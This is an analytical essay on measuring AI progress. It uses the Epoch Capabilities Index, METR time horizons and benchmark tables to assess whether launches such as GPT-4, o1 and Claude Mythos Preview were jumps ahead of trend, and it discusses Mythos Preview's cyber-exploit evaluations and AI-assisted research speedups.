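| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.8 | 8% |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed by definition | 2.5 | 7% |
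| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.4 | 7% |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.3 | 6% |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 | 6% |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 2.0 | 5% |
| Various | Eight other models | – | – | 6.5 in total | 18% |

The launches of September and December 2024 accounted for 35% of the rise. At an even pace, the six months from the record before them to the December launch would have accounted for 15%. They are also the only two records whose 90% interval lies entirely above that of the model they replaced. For every later step in the table, the old and new intervals overlap. A step with overlapping intervals may still be a real improvement, and the gains over several launches are clear, but the size of any one of these steps is very uncertain.

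The combined size of the two large steps is fairly certain. The previous record holder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has a fixed score, so the interval for o1 puts the total between 10.9 and 13.7 points. The size of the September step is less certain because the interval for o1-mini is wide. The 35% share also depends on the starting score, GPT-4's, and its interval of 120.8 to 130.1 alone allows any share from about 30% to 39%. The series also leaves out the jump to GPT-4, which would be another large step.

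Apart from those two launches, the pattern closely matches that of the steady developer described earlier. The median step in the table is 2.0 points, and the median time between records is about seven weeks, which at 14 points a year would produce a step of 1.9 points. From September 2024 to June 2026, no record is more than 2.2 points from Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, a gap equal to less than two months of progress. The line was fitted to those same models, which makes the match look slightly better. Even so, the index leaves little room for a hidden leap during that period.

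The gains look much less concentrated in those two launches on METR's series than on the ECI. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the two launches account for about 11% of the rise in METR's horizon, counted in doublings, and 47% of the rise in the ECI. Given that difference, "a third of all progress came from two launches" is best read as a fact about the ECI.

### The newest models

Several stronger models appeared after Epoch AI compiled the September table. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch AI's trend line had put the record at 165.3 for early September, when OpenAI released Astra, so Astra's score was on trend. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

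In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. The line is at about 168 in mid-November and does not reach 174 until April 2027, so the model was roughly five months early. The score is at the top of the 90% range that Epoch AI had projected for that week.

Fable 5.2's gain over Astra is 8 points in about two months, which would be the largest step in the series. The true step may be smaller, because another model could have held the record in between. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) also describes a change in the statistics behind the index, so the newest scores may not be fully comparable with the September table. Taken at face value, the scores show a rise of 47.8 points since GPT-4. The two launches of late 2024 account for 27% of that rise, and Fable 5.2's gain over Astra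 accounts for 17%.

That lead looks less secure on the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Fable 5.2 took first place with 65, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 still led at its maximum setting, but that the leading models tied at 62 when Fable 5.2 ran one setting lower. Some of its advantage therefore depends on how much computing a customer will pay for per answer.

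One point above the line is not enough to show that the trend has changed again. The answer depends on whether the next few records fall back towards the line, stay about five months ahead of it or pull further away.

### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, with a median of about seven weeks in the lead. o1 led the longest in that period, at 98 days, followed by o1-mini at 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84.

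These counts treat any rise in the top score, however small, as a change of lead. In the June 2026 edition of the index, Claude Fable 5 was just behind GPT-5.5 Pro and so had never led. The September edition put it just ahead. Epoch AI says several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. Despite the frequent changes, the lead has been unevenly shared. In the September table, OpenAI set 12 of the 17 records and accounted for about four-fifths of the rise.

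*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), a personal newsletter, gives a rough count of how often each company launches, based on 67 major releases by seven developers up to July 2026. The average gap between releases across all seven fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in 2026. Segreto attributes much of that fall to new companies entering the field, but the gaps also shrank within companies. OpenAI's fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, and Anthropic's fell from 116 to 55 to 29 over the same years.

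Many of those releases were not the company's best model, though. Epoch AI's September table makes it possible to count only the launches that beat everything the same company had released before. On this count, which is again the author's own, the picture is much calmer:

| Developer | Days per new best, 2025 | Days per new best, January–August 2026 | Largest gain over own best since January 2025 | Gain over the industry record at that launch |
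|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 73 | 81 | 4.8 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 73 | 61 | 7.5 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | none |
| Google DeepMind | 91 | 122 | 8.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.0 |

This rests on only two to five launches per company per period, so a near miss can change the result. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored less than a point below the company's best. Still, the interval between real improvements shows no sign of halving every year. Companies seem mostly to have added smaller and cheaper models and minor updates. Segreto himself suspects that part of the fall came from companies switching to incremental releases, a change each can make only once.

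The last two columns show how competition smooths progress in real launches. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 8.4 points better than anything Google had sold before, a large jump for its customers. It raised the industry's best score by only 2 points because OpenAI had already made most of that gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly as big an advance for Anthropic but did not set an industry record.

### Whether progress is levelling off

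In a February 2026 preprint, Ge and colleagues read METR's data in the opposite way, arguing that the apparently exponential growth could consist of two waves, each of which levels off. Their evidence is two fits to the 15 record-setting models in METR's data, the last of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025.

The simpler fit uses one S-shaped curve, which rises faster and faster until an inflection point and then flattens towards a ceiling. METR had found that the inflection point of such a curve was far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, which has already passed.

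Their main model separates the base model from its reasoning ability:

$$h(t) = \gamma_1 \, b(t)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\bigr)$$

Here *h* is the time horizon, *b* is base capability and *r* is reasoning capability, which is zero for models that do not reason. Both *b* and *r* are S-curves, and the two constants set how much each contributes. Because the parts multiply, a new S-curve can keep the total rising fast while an older one flattens. The paper proves that a product of staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first, then at a falling percentage rate, and stops growing once the last curve levels off. In the fitted version, base capability reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

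The statistical support for this is thin. The single S-curve fits far better than METR's exponential when error is measured in minutes, but Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise that error, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models, since a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts for more than getting GPT-4's horizon completely wrong. Ge and colleagues admit that such comparisons are unfair, that they tested the curves on the same data they had fitted, and that their main model has more parameters than METR's. They say that levelling off and continued exponential growth are both plausible.

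Results since then count against both fits. A single S-curve levels off at twice its height at the bend. The record horizon around June 2025 was about 100 minutes, between o3 at 91 and xAI's Grok 4 at 110, which implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had an estimated horizon of almost five hours, though its interval included values below that ceiling. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was entirely above the ceiling, with a lower bound of five hours.

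The two-wave model is harder to test on METR's tasks, because its forecast departs from the exponential just as the measurements become unreliable. The ECI can test it indirectly, because it follows the logarithm of the horizon, and proportional growth in an S-curve is already slowing by the time the curve bends. If the reasoning curve was due to bend in June 2026, the ECI should have been gaining fewer points a year by then. Instead, it gained 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, and about 15 from Claude Fable 5 to GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 then scored well above the trend line.

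This is strong evidence against the dates in the forecast, at least for the kinds of work that benchmarks cover, but weaker evidence against the idea behind them. Ge and colleagues say that progress will plateau unless another breakthrough arrives on the scale of reasoning, and a defender could argue that one arrived during 2026. Any continued growth can be explained this way afterwards, so the idea is testable only if someone specifies in advance what would count as a breakthrough. The idea is still a good reason not to extend the line of 14 points a year very far, since that line covers only two years and most of the models on it come from the same wave of reasoning research.

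## The jumps to GPT-4 and to reasoning models

Epoch AI fits two trend lines to the ECI, one starting at GPT-4 and the other at the first reasoning models. These are the launches that people most often call jumps. A line that starts at a launch cannot show how far the launch departed from earlier progress, so measuring that requires comparing each model with the ones before it.

### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

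OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It scores 126.2 on the ECI, 13.2 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 113.0. This gap is about twice the step at o1-mini.

Epoch AI's regular index leaves out models from before 2023, so the oldest GPT-3.5 in it is the June 2023 version, released three months after GPT-4. OpenAI updated GPT-4 on the same day, and the update scores 121.9, only 9 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo score 118.2 and 114.3. OpenAI may have made the models better or worse between versions, but the uncertainty intervals are wide enough to explain all of these differences. The intervals for the original GPT-4 and the June GPT-3.5 Turbo do not overlap, so GPT-4 was clearly better, though the size of the gap is uncertain by several points.

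OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on exams written for people. OpenAI did not train the models specifically for these exams. It scored each exam with and without the questions that had appeared in the training data, and reported the lower score.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for US lawyers (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| LSAT, for law-school applicants (out of 180) | 149 | 163 |
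| SAT Math (out of 800) | 590 | 700 |
| US biology olympiad semifinal (out of 150) | 43 | 87 |
| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (out of 5) | 2 | 2 |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |
| Hard Leetcode programming problems (out of 45) | 0 | 3 |

GPT-4 did far better on some exams, but its writing scores did not improve, and it remained in the bottom 5% of competitors on Codeforces, a site for programming contests.

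On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 75.2% for the best earlier system of any kind. On HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, GPT-4 solved 67.0% of the problems and GPT-3.5 solved 48.1%. But researchers had closed nearly all of that gap before GPT-4 came out. They reached 65.8% by combining GPT-3.5 with CodeT, a method for choosing among many programs that a model writes.

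GPT-4 gained most of its exam ability in pretraining. OpenAI found that the model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions before and after post-training.

Comparing training compute would show whether GPT-4 was simply a much bigger investment, but OpenAI did not publish the model's training compute or size, citing competition and safety. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold each year. At that rate, a model trained a year after GPT-3.5 would use five times as much compute. If GPT-4 used more than that, it was ahead of the trend, but the technical report does not give enough information to tell.

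### The bar exam result

OpenAI's best-known claim was that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that OpenAI had not given a source for this percentile. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, but the figure roughly matches an unofficial conversion chart based on the February bar exam in Illinois.

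February is a bad month for the comparison, because most candidates then are retaking an exam that they failed in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. Martínez estimated GPT-4's rank against other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th (48th in the abstract) | 15th |

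He reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice half of the exam but doubted the essay score, because the graders had not followed the official procedure.

The correction weakens the claim that GPT-4 was as good as a strong lawyer much more than it weakens the claim that GPT-4 was a big improvement. Martínez put GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so GPT-4 still scored 60 percentile points higher.

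Percentiles are a poor measure of a jump because candidates bunch together in the middle. By the same estimates, going from 290 to 300 moves a first-time candidate from the 53rd percentile to the 64th, while going from 360 to 370 moves them only from the 98th to the 99th. The rise from 213 to 298 marks is impressive even without the percentiles, and it doesn't depend on who else took the exam.

### Why OpenAI could predict the loss but not every skill

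OpenAI had a good idea of how well GPT-4 would turn out soon after training began. Developers track pretraining by a number called the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI trained small models with the same methods, on a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted a curve to their losses:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *b* is negative, and *c* is the loss that would remain no matter how much computing power the developer added. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on some of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data.

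OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval. It found that the average logarithm of a model's success rate followed another simple curve:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}[\log(\text{success rate})] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

When *α* and *k* are positive, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as *C* grows, and the success rate rises towards 100%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its forecasts before training finished. The forecasts were mostly accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

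OpenAI could use this method only on problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of attempts. If the small models never solve a problem, there is no success rate to extrapolate.

A trend can also reverse. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out, models had been getting worse as they grew. GPT-4 did better, although it would have done worse still if the trend had continued.

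So developers can forecast the loss accurately and still be surprised by a model's skills, because the loss is an average over an enormous number of small predictions and a particular skill may affect very few of them. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) described this combination a year before GPT-4. It argued that scaling laws make it less risky to pay for a bigger model, even though nobody can predict precisely how the model will do on a given task.

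*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) is more optimistic. It summarises each model's results on standard benchmarks in a few numbers and uses these to predict performance on other tasks. With data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5, the method correctly predicts how well GPT-4 works as an agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps). But GPT-4 had been public for over a year when the paper came out. The method also needs a model's ordinary benchmark scores, so it is more useful to someone who already has a new model than to someone deciding whether to train it.

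The loss forecast was accurate, which means GPT-4 gained about as much from its computing power as expected from the smaller models' results. If GPT-4 was a departure from trend, the likely causes are the amount OpenAI spent and the changes in method since GPT-3.5, not a sudden increase in the returns to scale.

### What reasoning training changed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, the same day and the full model in December. An ordinary language model starts answering immediately unless the user asks it to work step by step. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write a long chain of thought before answering. During training, the model got better at correcting its mistakes, breaking hard steps into easier ones and trying another approach when one failed.

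OpenAI did not explain how it decided which attempts to reward. In *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, guesses that software checked answers in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that people labelled examples in less formal fields.

Reasoning models gave developers two new ways to improve answers with more computing power. On AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1's accuracy rose smoothly both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning before it answered. Each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power.

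As a result, the same weights no longer have a single score. The full o1 got 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring system ranked 1,000 answers. ARC Prize concluded that a fair comparison of two such systems has to include the computing power they use as well as their answers.

The gains over GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, varied widely by subject. All the scores in the table are for a single attempt, except the Codeforces rankings, where OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem.

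| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH, competition problems | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| Codeforces, rank among human competitors | 11th percentile | 62nd | 89th |
| GPQA Diamond (expert science questions), physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
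| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

(Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12%.)

AIME gives no partial credit, so the scoring rule could be exaggerating the jump. Suppose each problem takes ten independent steps. The rise from 9.3% to 74.4% then means the chance of getting each step right rose from about 79% to 97%. Errors per step still fall about sevenfold, so the scoring rule alone does not explain the jump.

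Scores improved much less in biology than in physics, presumably because biology depends more on knowing facts. MMLU scores had little room left to improve, and the full o1 scored slightly below o1-preview. When people compared anonymous answers to open-ended prompts, they strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

GPT-4o was also a weak baseline on some tests. On the public ARC-AGI puzzles, o1-preview scored 21.2% and GPT-4o 9%, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 21%. Claude took about 0.3 minutes per puzzle, compared with 4.2 for o1-preview. On a less public set of puzzles, o1-preview scored 18% and Claude 14%.

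Some of the benefit of extra computing was available without training a new model. ARC Prize reports that Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% on ARC-AGI by having GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per puzzle and checking each against the worked examples. This method only works when answers can be checked, while a model that can find its own mistakes is useful on many more problems.

OpenAI released o3, the next large model in the series, on 16 April 2025, after announcing it in December. It scores 147.1 on the ECI, 4.4 points above o1. OpenAI released a smaller model, o4-mini, on the same day. It scores 146.4, so the gains from reasoning training evidently did not require the largest model.

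### How fast rivals matched o1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. R1 scores 139.7 on the ECI, about 4 points above o1-preview and 3 below the full o1. DeepSeek trained it from the same base as its ordinary model DeepSeek-V3, which scores 133.1. The intervals for R1 and V3 do not overlap, so the gap between them is good evidence that the new kind of training also produced a large gain outside OpenAI.

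Other companies were close behind. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came out a day after R1 and scored about the same as o1-preview. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed on 24 February and scored within a point of the full o1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a new record in March. Epoch AI (2026) similarly describes R1 as closing the gap with American frontier models that were only months old.

Four companies built similar models within six months, which looks much more like the spread of a method. I would expect a slower and patchier response if the advance had depended on weights that only OpenAI held. OpenAI had told its rivals which approach worked and that it kept improving with more computing power. It hid o1's raw chains of thought, partly for competitive reasons, but that did not preserve its lead for long.

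The rivals may have started similar projects before September 2024 or learned from o1's visible answers, so the speed of their response does not show that they worked independently. Either way, they did not need a copy of o1 to catch up.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

People expected big jumps from two later OpenAI models because of their names. GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, was a large model that did not reason at length before answering. It scores 137.6, higher than any earlier model of that type and about four months ahead of Epoch AI's line for such models. That is 8.8 points above the first GPT-4o, from May 2024.

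But o1 had scored 5 points higher than GPT-4.5 ten weeks earlier, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 4 points higher. GPT-4.5 did not move the frontier, because reasoning, a newer method, had already given other models a larger gain. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, another model without reasoning, which scored almost the same.

GPT-5 set a record in August 2025, but only by 2.5 points. Its score was within 0.1 points of Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models.

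Wildeford noted in *GPT-5* that the model's advance in difficult mathematics was in line with the trend and that it did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on either version of ARC-AGI. It came first on his favourite test of research ability, but by less than the margin of error.

GPT-5 looks far more impressive next to GPT-4, which it beats by 23.8 points. Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5, using the benchmarks that mattered in each period, and found dramatic improvements both times. But other models had already covered 21.3 of those points before GPT-5 came out, so someone who had followed every release would have seen only a small improvement.

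### Which launches were ahead of trend

The AI Impacts measure requires a rate of earlier progress, which is hard to choose for the early launches. The 8.3 points a year that Epoch AI found before April 2024 includes GPT-4's own jump, and the 6 points a year for models without reasoning covers only progress after that jump, so the table uses both rates.

| Launch | Rise over previous record | Time since previous record | Assumed rate (points a year) | Discontinuity |
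|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13.2 points | 12 months | 8.3 or 6 | 7 or 14 months |
| o1-mini and o1 together | 12.7 | 6 months | 8.3 or 6 | 12 or 19 months |
| o3 | 2.4 | 16 days | 14 | under 2 months |
| GPT-4.5 | none | – | – | none |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 | 58 days | 14 | about a week |

GPT-4's step equals 1.6 to 2.2 years of progress at these rates. The table counts from March 2022, when Epoch AI's extended index begins with GPT-3.5. If GPT-4's true score was closer to that of its June version, the discontinuity shrinks to between one and six months. If GPT-4 was held longer before release than GPT-3.5, the discontinuity would be larger when measured from the dates the models were completed.

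GPT-4 was therefore probably ahead of trend on the ECI, but it is not a robust discontinuity in Grace's sense, because there are too few earlier scores to establish a trend. Better evidence of a jump is that no other model beat it on the index for almost a year, whereas the usual lead since then has been about seven weeks. That lead may be partly due to how few companies could attempt such a large training run in 2023.

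The first reasoning models pass the test on the ECI more clearly. Even if ordinary models were already improving by 11 points a year, the rate they reached in late 2024, o1 was about eight months ahead of that trend. Release timing could explain that lead only if Anthropic had held back Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the previous record holder, for about eight months, which is hard to believe because it came out less than four months after Claude 3 Opus. However, o1-preview was not a jump in the length of software tasks that an agent could complete, since its METR time horizon was barely longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

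None of the three later launches passes. o3 was a little early, GPT-5 was on time, and GPT-4.5 was behind models that were already public.

By these estimates, o1 was further ahead of the old trend than GPT-4 had been, but it held the record for only about three months, compared with a year for GPT-4. Other companies quickly adopted the new method, and their models soon achieved much of the same gain.

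## Claude Mythos Preview and the launches after it

Claude Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, was the model people most often called a jump after the first reasoning models. On Anthropic's index, it was about five months ahead of the company's earlier trend. An outside estimate on the public ECI puts it only one or two months ahead of the industry. Both can be right, because Anthropic's earlier models had been behind the industry's best. The clearest jump was in writing working attacks on software, and a good part of that gain seems to have come late in development.

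### Anthropic's test for a change of pace

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a test that uses its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). Anthropic combined its internal results with public ones, including Epoch AI's scores for other companies' models, and used Ho and colleagues' method to place them all on one scale. The data cover about 300 models, mostly drawn from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few tests and models link the internal and public results, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.2 on the public index but about 152.5 on Anthropic's, according to *How good is Mythos?*, a blog analysis from May 2026.

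Anthropic then kept the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model and dropped any model that did not beat its predecessors. It plotted the remaining scores over time, chose one model as a breakpoint, and fitted one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means that the pace doubled. Anthropic ran the test three times, using each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint.

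The lowest ratio, 1.86, comes from placing the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, where the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 AECI points a year. The highest, 4.3, comes from placing it at Opus 4.6, where the rate rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The high figure is much less reliable, because Mythos Preview is the only model after Opus 4.6 and came just two months later. Over such a short interval, an error of three points in its score changes the slope by 18 points a year, more than the earlier rate.

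Errors of that size are quite possible. When Anthropic recalculated the index in June, the best Mythos Preview snapshot scored 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. The main problem is a shortage of hard benchmarks. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so they show that the model is good but can't measure its ability precisely.

The intervals may also be too narrow. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These samples overlap heavily, so they vary less than independently chosen sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, the real uncertainty would be about twice the spread between the samples. Anthropic says the choice of benchmarks is its greatest uncertainty and that another reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

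A model's distance from the earlier trend line is a steadier measure than the slope ratio. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a trend of 13.6 points a year to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or five months of progress. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, or less than a month, which Anthropic considered within error. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the public nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and conceded that it was the weaker model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

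Not every test shows an unusual leap. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. After fixing a fault in the test, Anthropic measured average speedups of 16 times for Opus 4.5, 31 times for Opus 4.6 and 61 times for Mythos Preview. The speedup roughly doubled with each new model, first over ten weeks and then over two months.

### Whether AI produced the gain

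The cause of the jump matters as much as its size, because if AI models had done the research behind it, each new model might speed up work on the next. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

The most direct evidence came from Anthropic's interviews with the people behind the gains, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic keeps the details secret for competitive reasons, so the public cannot check this, but it told some outside reviewers more.

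In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. The company investigated these claims too, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or different in kind. Some apparent discoveries came from the model competently carrying out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic followed up only the positive claims, so it could not have found contributions that staff had overlooked.

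Another of its reasons is that only older models could have helped build Mythos Preview, so the model's score cannot measure how much it speeds up research. That effect would appear in later models.

The most disputable reason is a calculation. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because ideas also need computing power to test them, and that doubling the pace would require roughly ten times as much uplift. The simplest way to express this is with a constant elasticity *ε*, which measures how strongly progress responds to productivity:

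$$\text{progress multiplier} = u^{\,\varepsilon}$$

Here *u* is the productivity uplift. If it takes an uplift of 40 to double the pace, *ε* is about 0.19, and an uplift of 4 makes progress only about 30% faster. Ryan Greenblatt, who ran the GPT-4o experiment on ARC-AGI, estimated that a fourfold uplift would make progress about 75% faster. That implies an *ε* of about 0.40, in which case an uplift of less than 6 would be enough to double the pace.

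Anthropic could therefore have been far from its threshold or quite close to it, depending on a number that nobody has measured well. The estimate of fourfold productivity is also uncertain, because it came from an informal, voluntary staff poll, and Anthropic doubted that quick answers to such a question would be reliable.

### Writing exploits and finding flaws

Anthropic's claim of a leap was strongest for hacking. The evidence differs for the two skills involved, finding vulnerabilities (weaknesses in software) and writing exploits (working attacks that use known weaknesses).

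In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit writing. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

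A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had reached a very different answer. It pooled the cyber tests then available and estimated that Mythos Preview was less than a month ahead of trend, and GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. The strongest evidence came from the CyberGym benchmark, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly what the trend predicted, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%.

*How good is Mythos?* treated CyberGym as unsaturated, but Epoch AI found that about 5% of its problems lacked sufficiently specific descriptions and suspected that the best models were already near the true ceiling. Anthropic later dropped the benchmark as saturated in its system card for Claude Opus 5. If Epoch AI and Anthropic are right, the near-tie would be expected even if one model were much better than the other. Epoch AI could also use newer and harder benchmarks, which account for much of Mythos Preview's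 lead. Epoch AI's later analysis is more convincing on exploit writing.

Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. Some of this increase may reflect spending rather than a more capable model, because Anthropic was also offering its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending.

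Some evidence supports that explanation. The security startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily audited code library whose developers had reportedly used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

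Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Several partners also valued its ability to judge which flaws were serious and its low rate of false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the low rate of false alarms comes partly from the model's skill with exploits, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Fewer false alarms save people a lot of time, so the practical benefit may be large even if Mythos Preview finds few flaws that older models would miss.

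A fair test of the jump in finding vulnerabilities would give an older model and Mythos Preview the same code and budget. Epoch AI knows of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so the size of the jump remains unknown.

### The early checkpoint and the April version

Part of the dispute arose because people were comparing different versions of Mythos Preview. Some outside groups had tested an early checkpoint, which Epoch AI found very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skill. The April version was much stronger. The result from Microsoft's cyber benchmark, which *How good is Mythos?* cited as an example of one exactly on trend, came from the early checkpoint.

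The difference is clearest in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI places a model on a simulated computer network and records how far it gets through a sequence of attack steps. One such exercise, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert over ten hours, according to an estimate cited by Anthropic. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10.

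Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the task, but *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt. Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead of trend in the average number of steps completed.

None of those first attempts completed Cooling Tower, a harder exercise. The April version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it, and no other model had yet done so. Both exercises are easier than attacking a well-defended organisation, because they have no active defenders and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms.

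On Epoch AI's cyber index, the early checkpoint was roughly three months ahead of trend, about the same as GPT-5.5, and the April version was seven months ahead. By these central estimates, more than half of the lead appeared between the two versions, though the wide intervals make the exact share very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. If the checkpoint that outsiders tested was close to that one, much of the gain in hacking skill came after internal use began, and weights stolen in February would not have included it.

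This suggests that the leap the public saw on one day built up over several weeks inside the company. Two versions are too few to show whether the improvement was steady. They also don't show that research as a whole had sped up, since any model improves quickly during training.

### A larger model or a faster pace

Mythos Preview may be the start of a faster trend, a one-time gain from a larger model, or a sign that Anthropic is catching up with its rivals.

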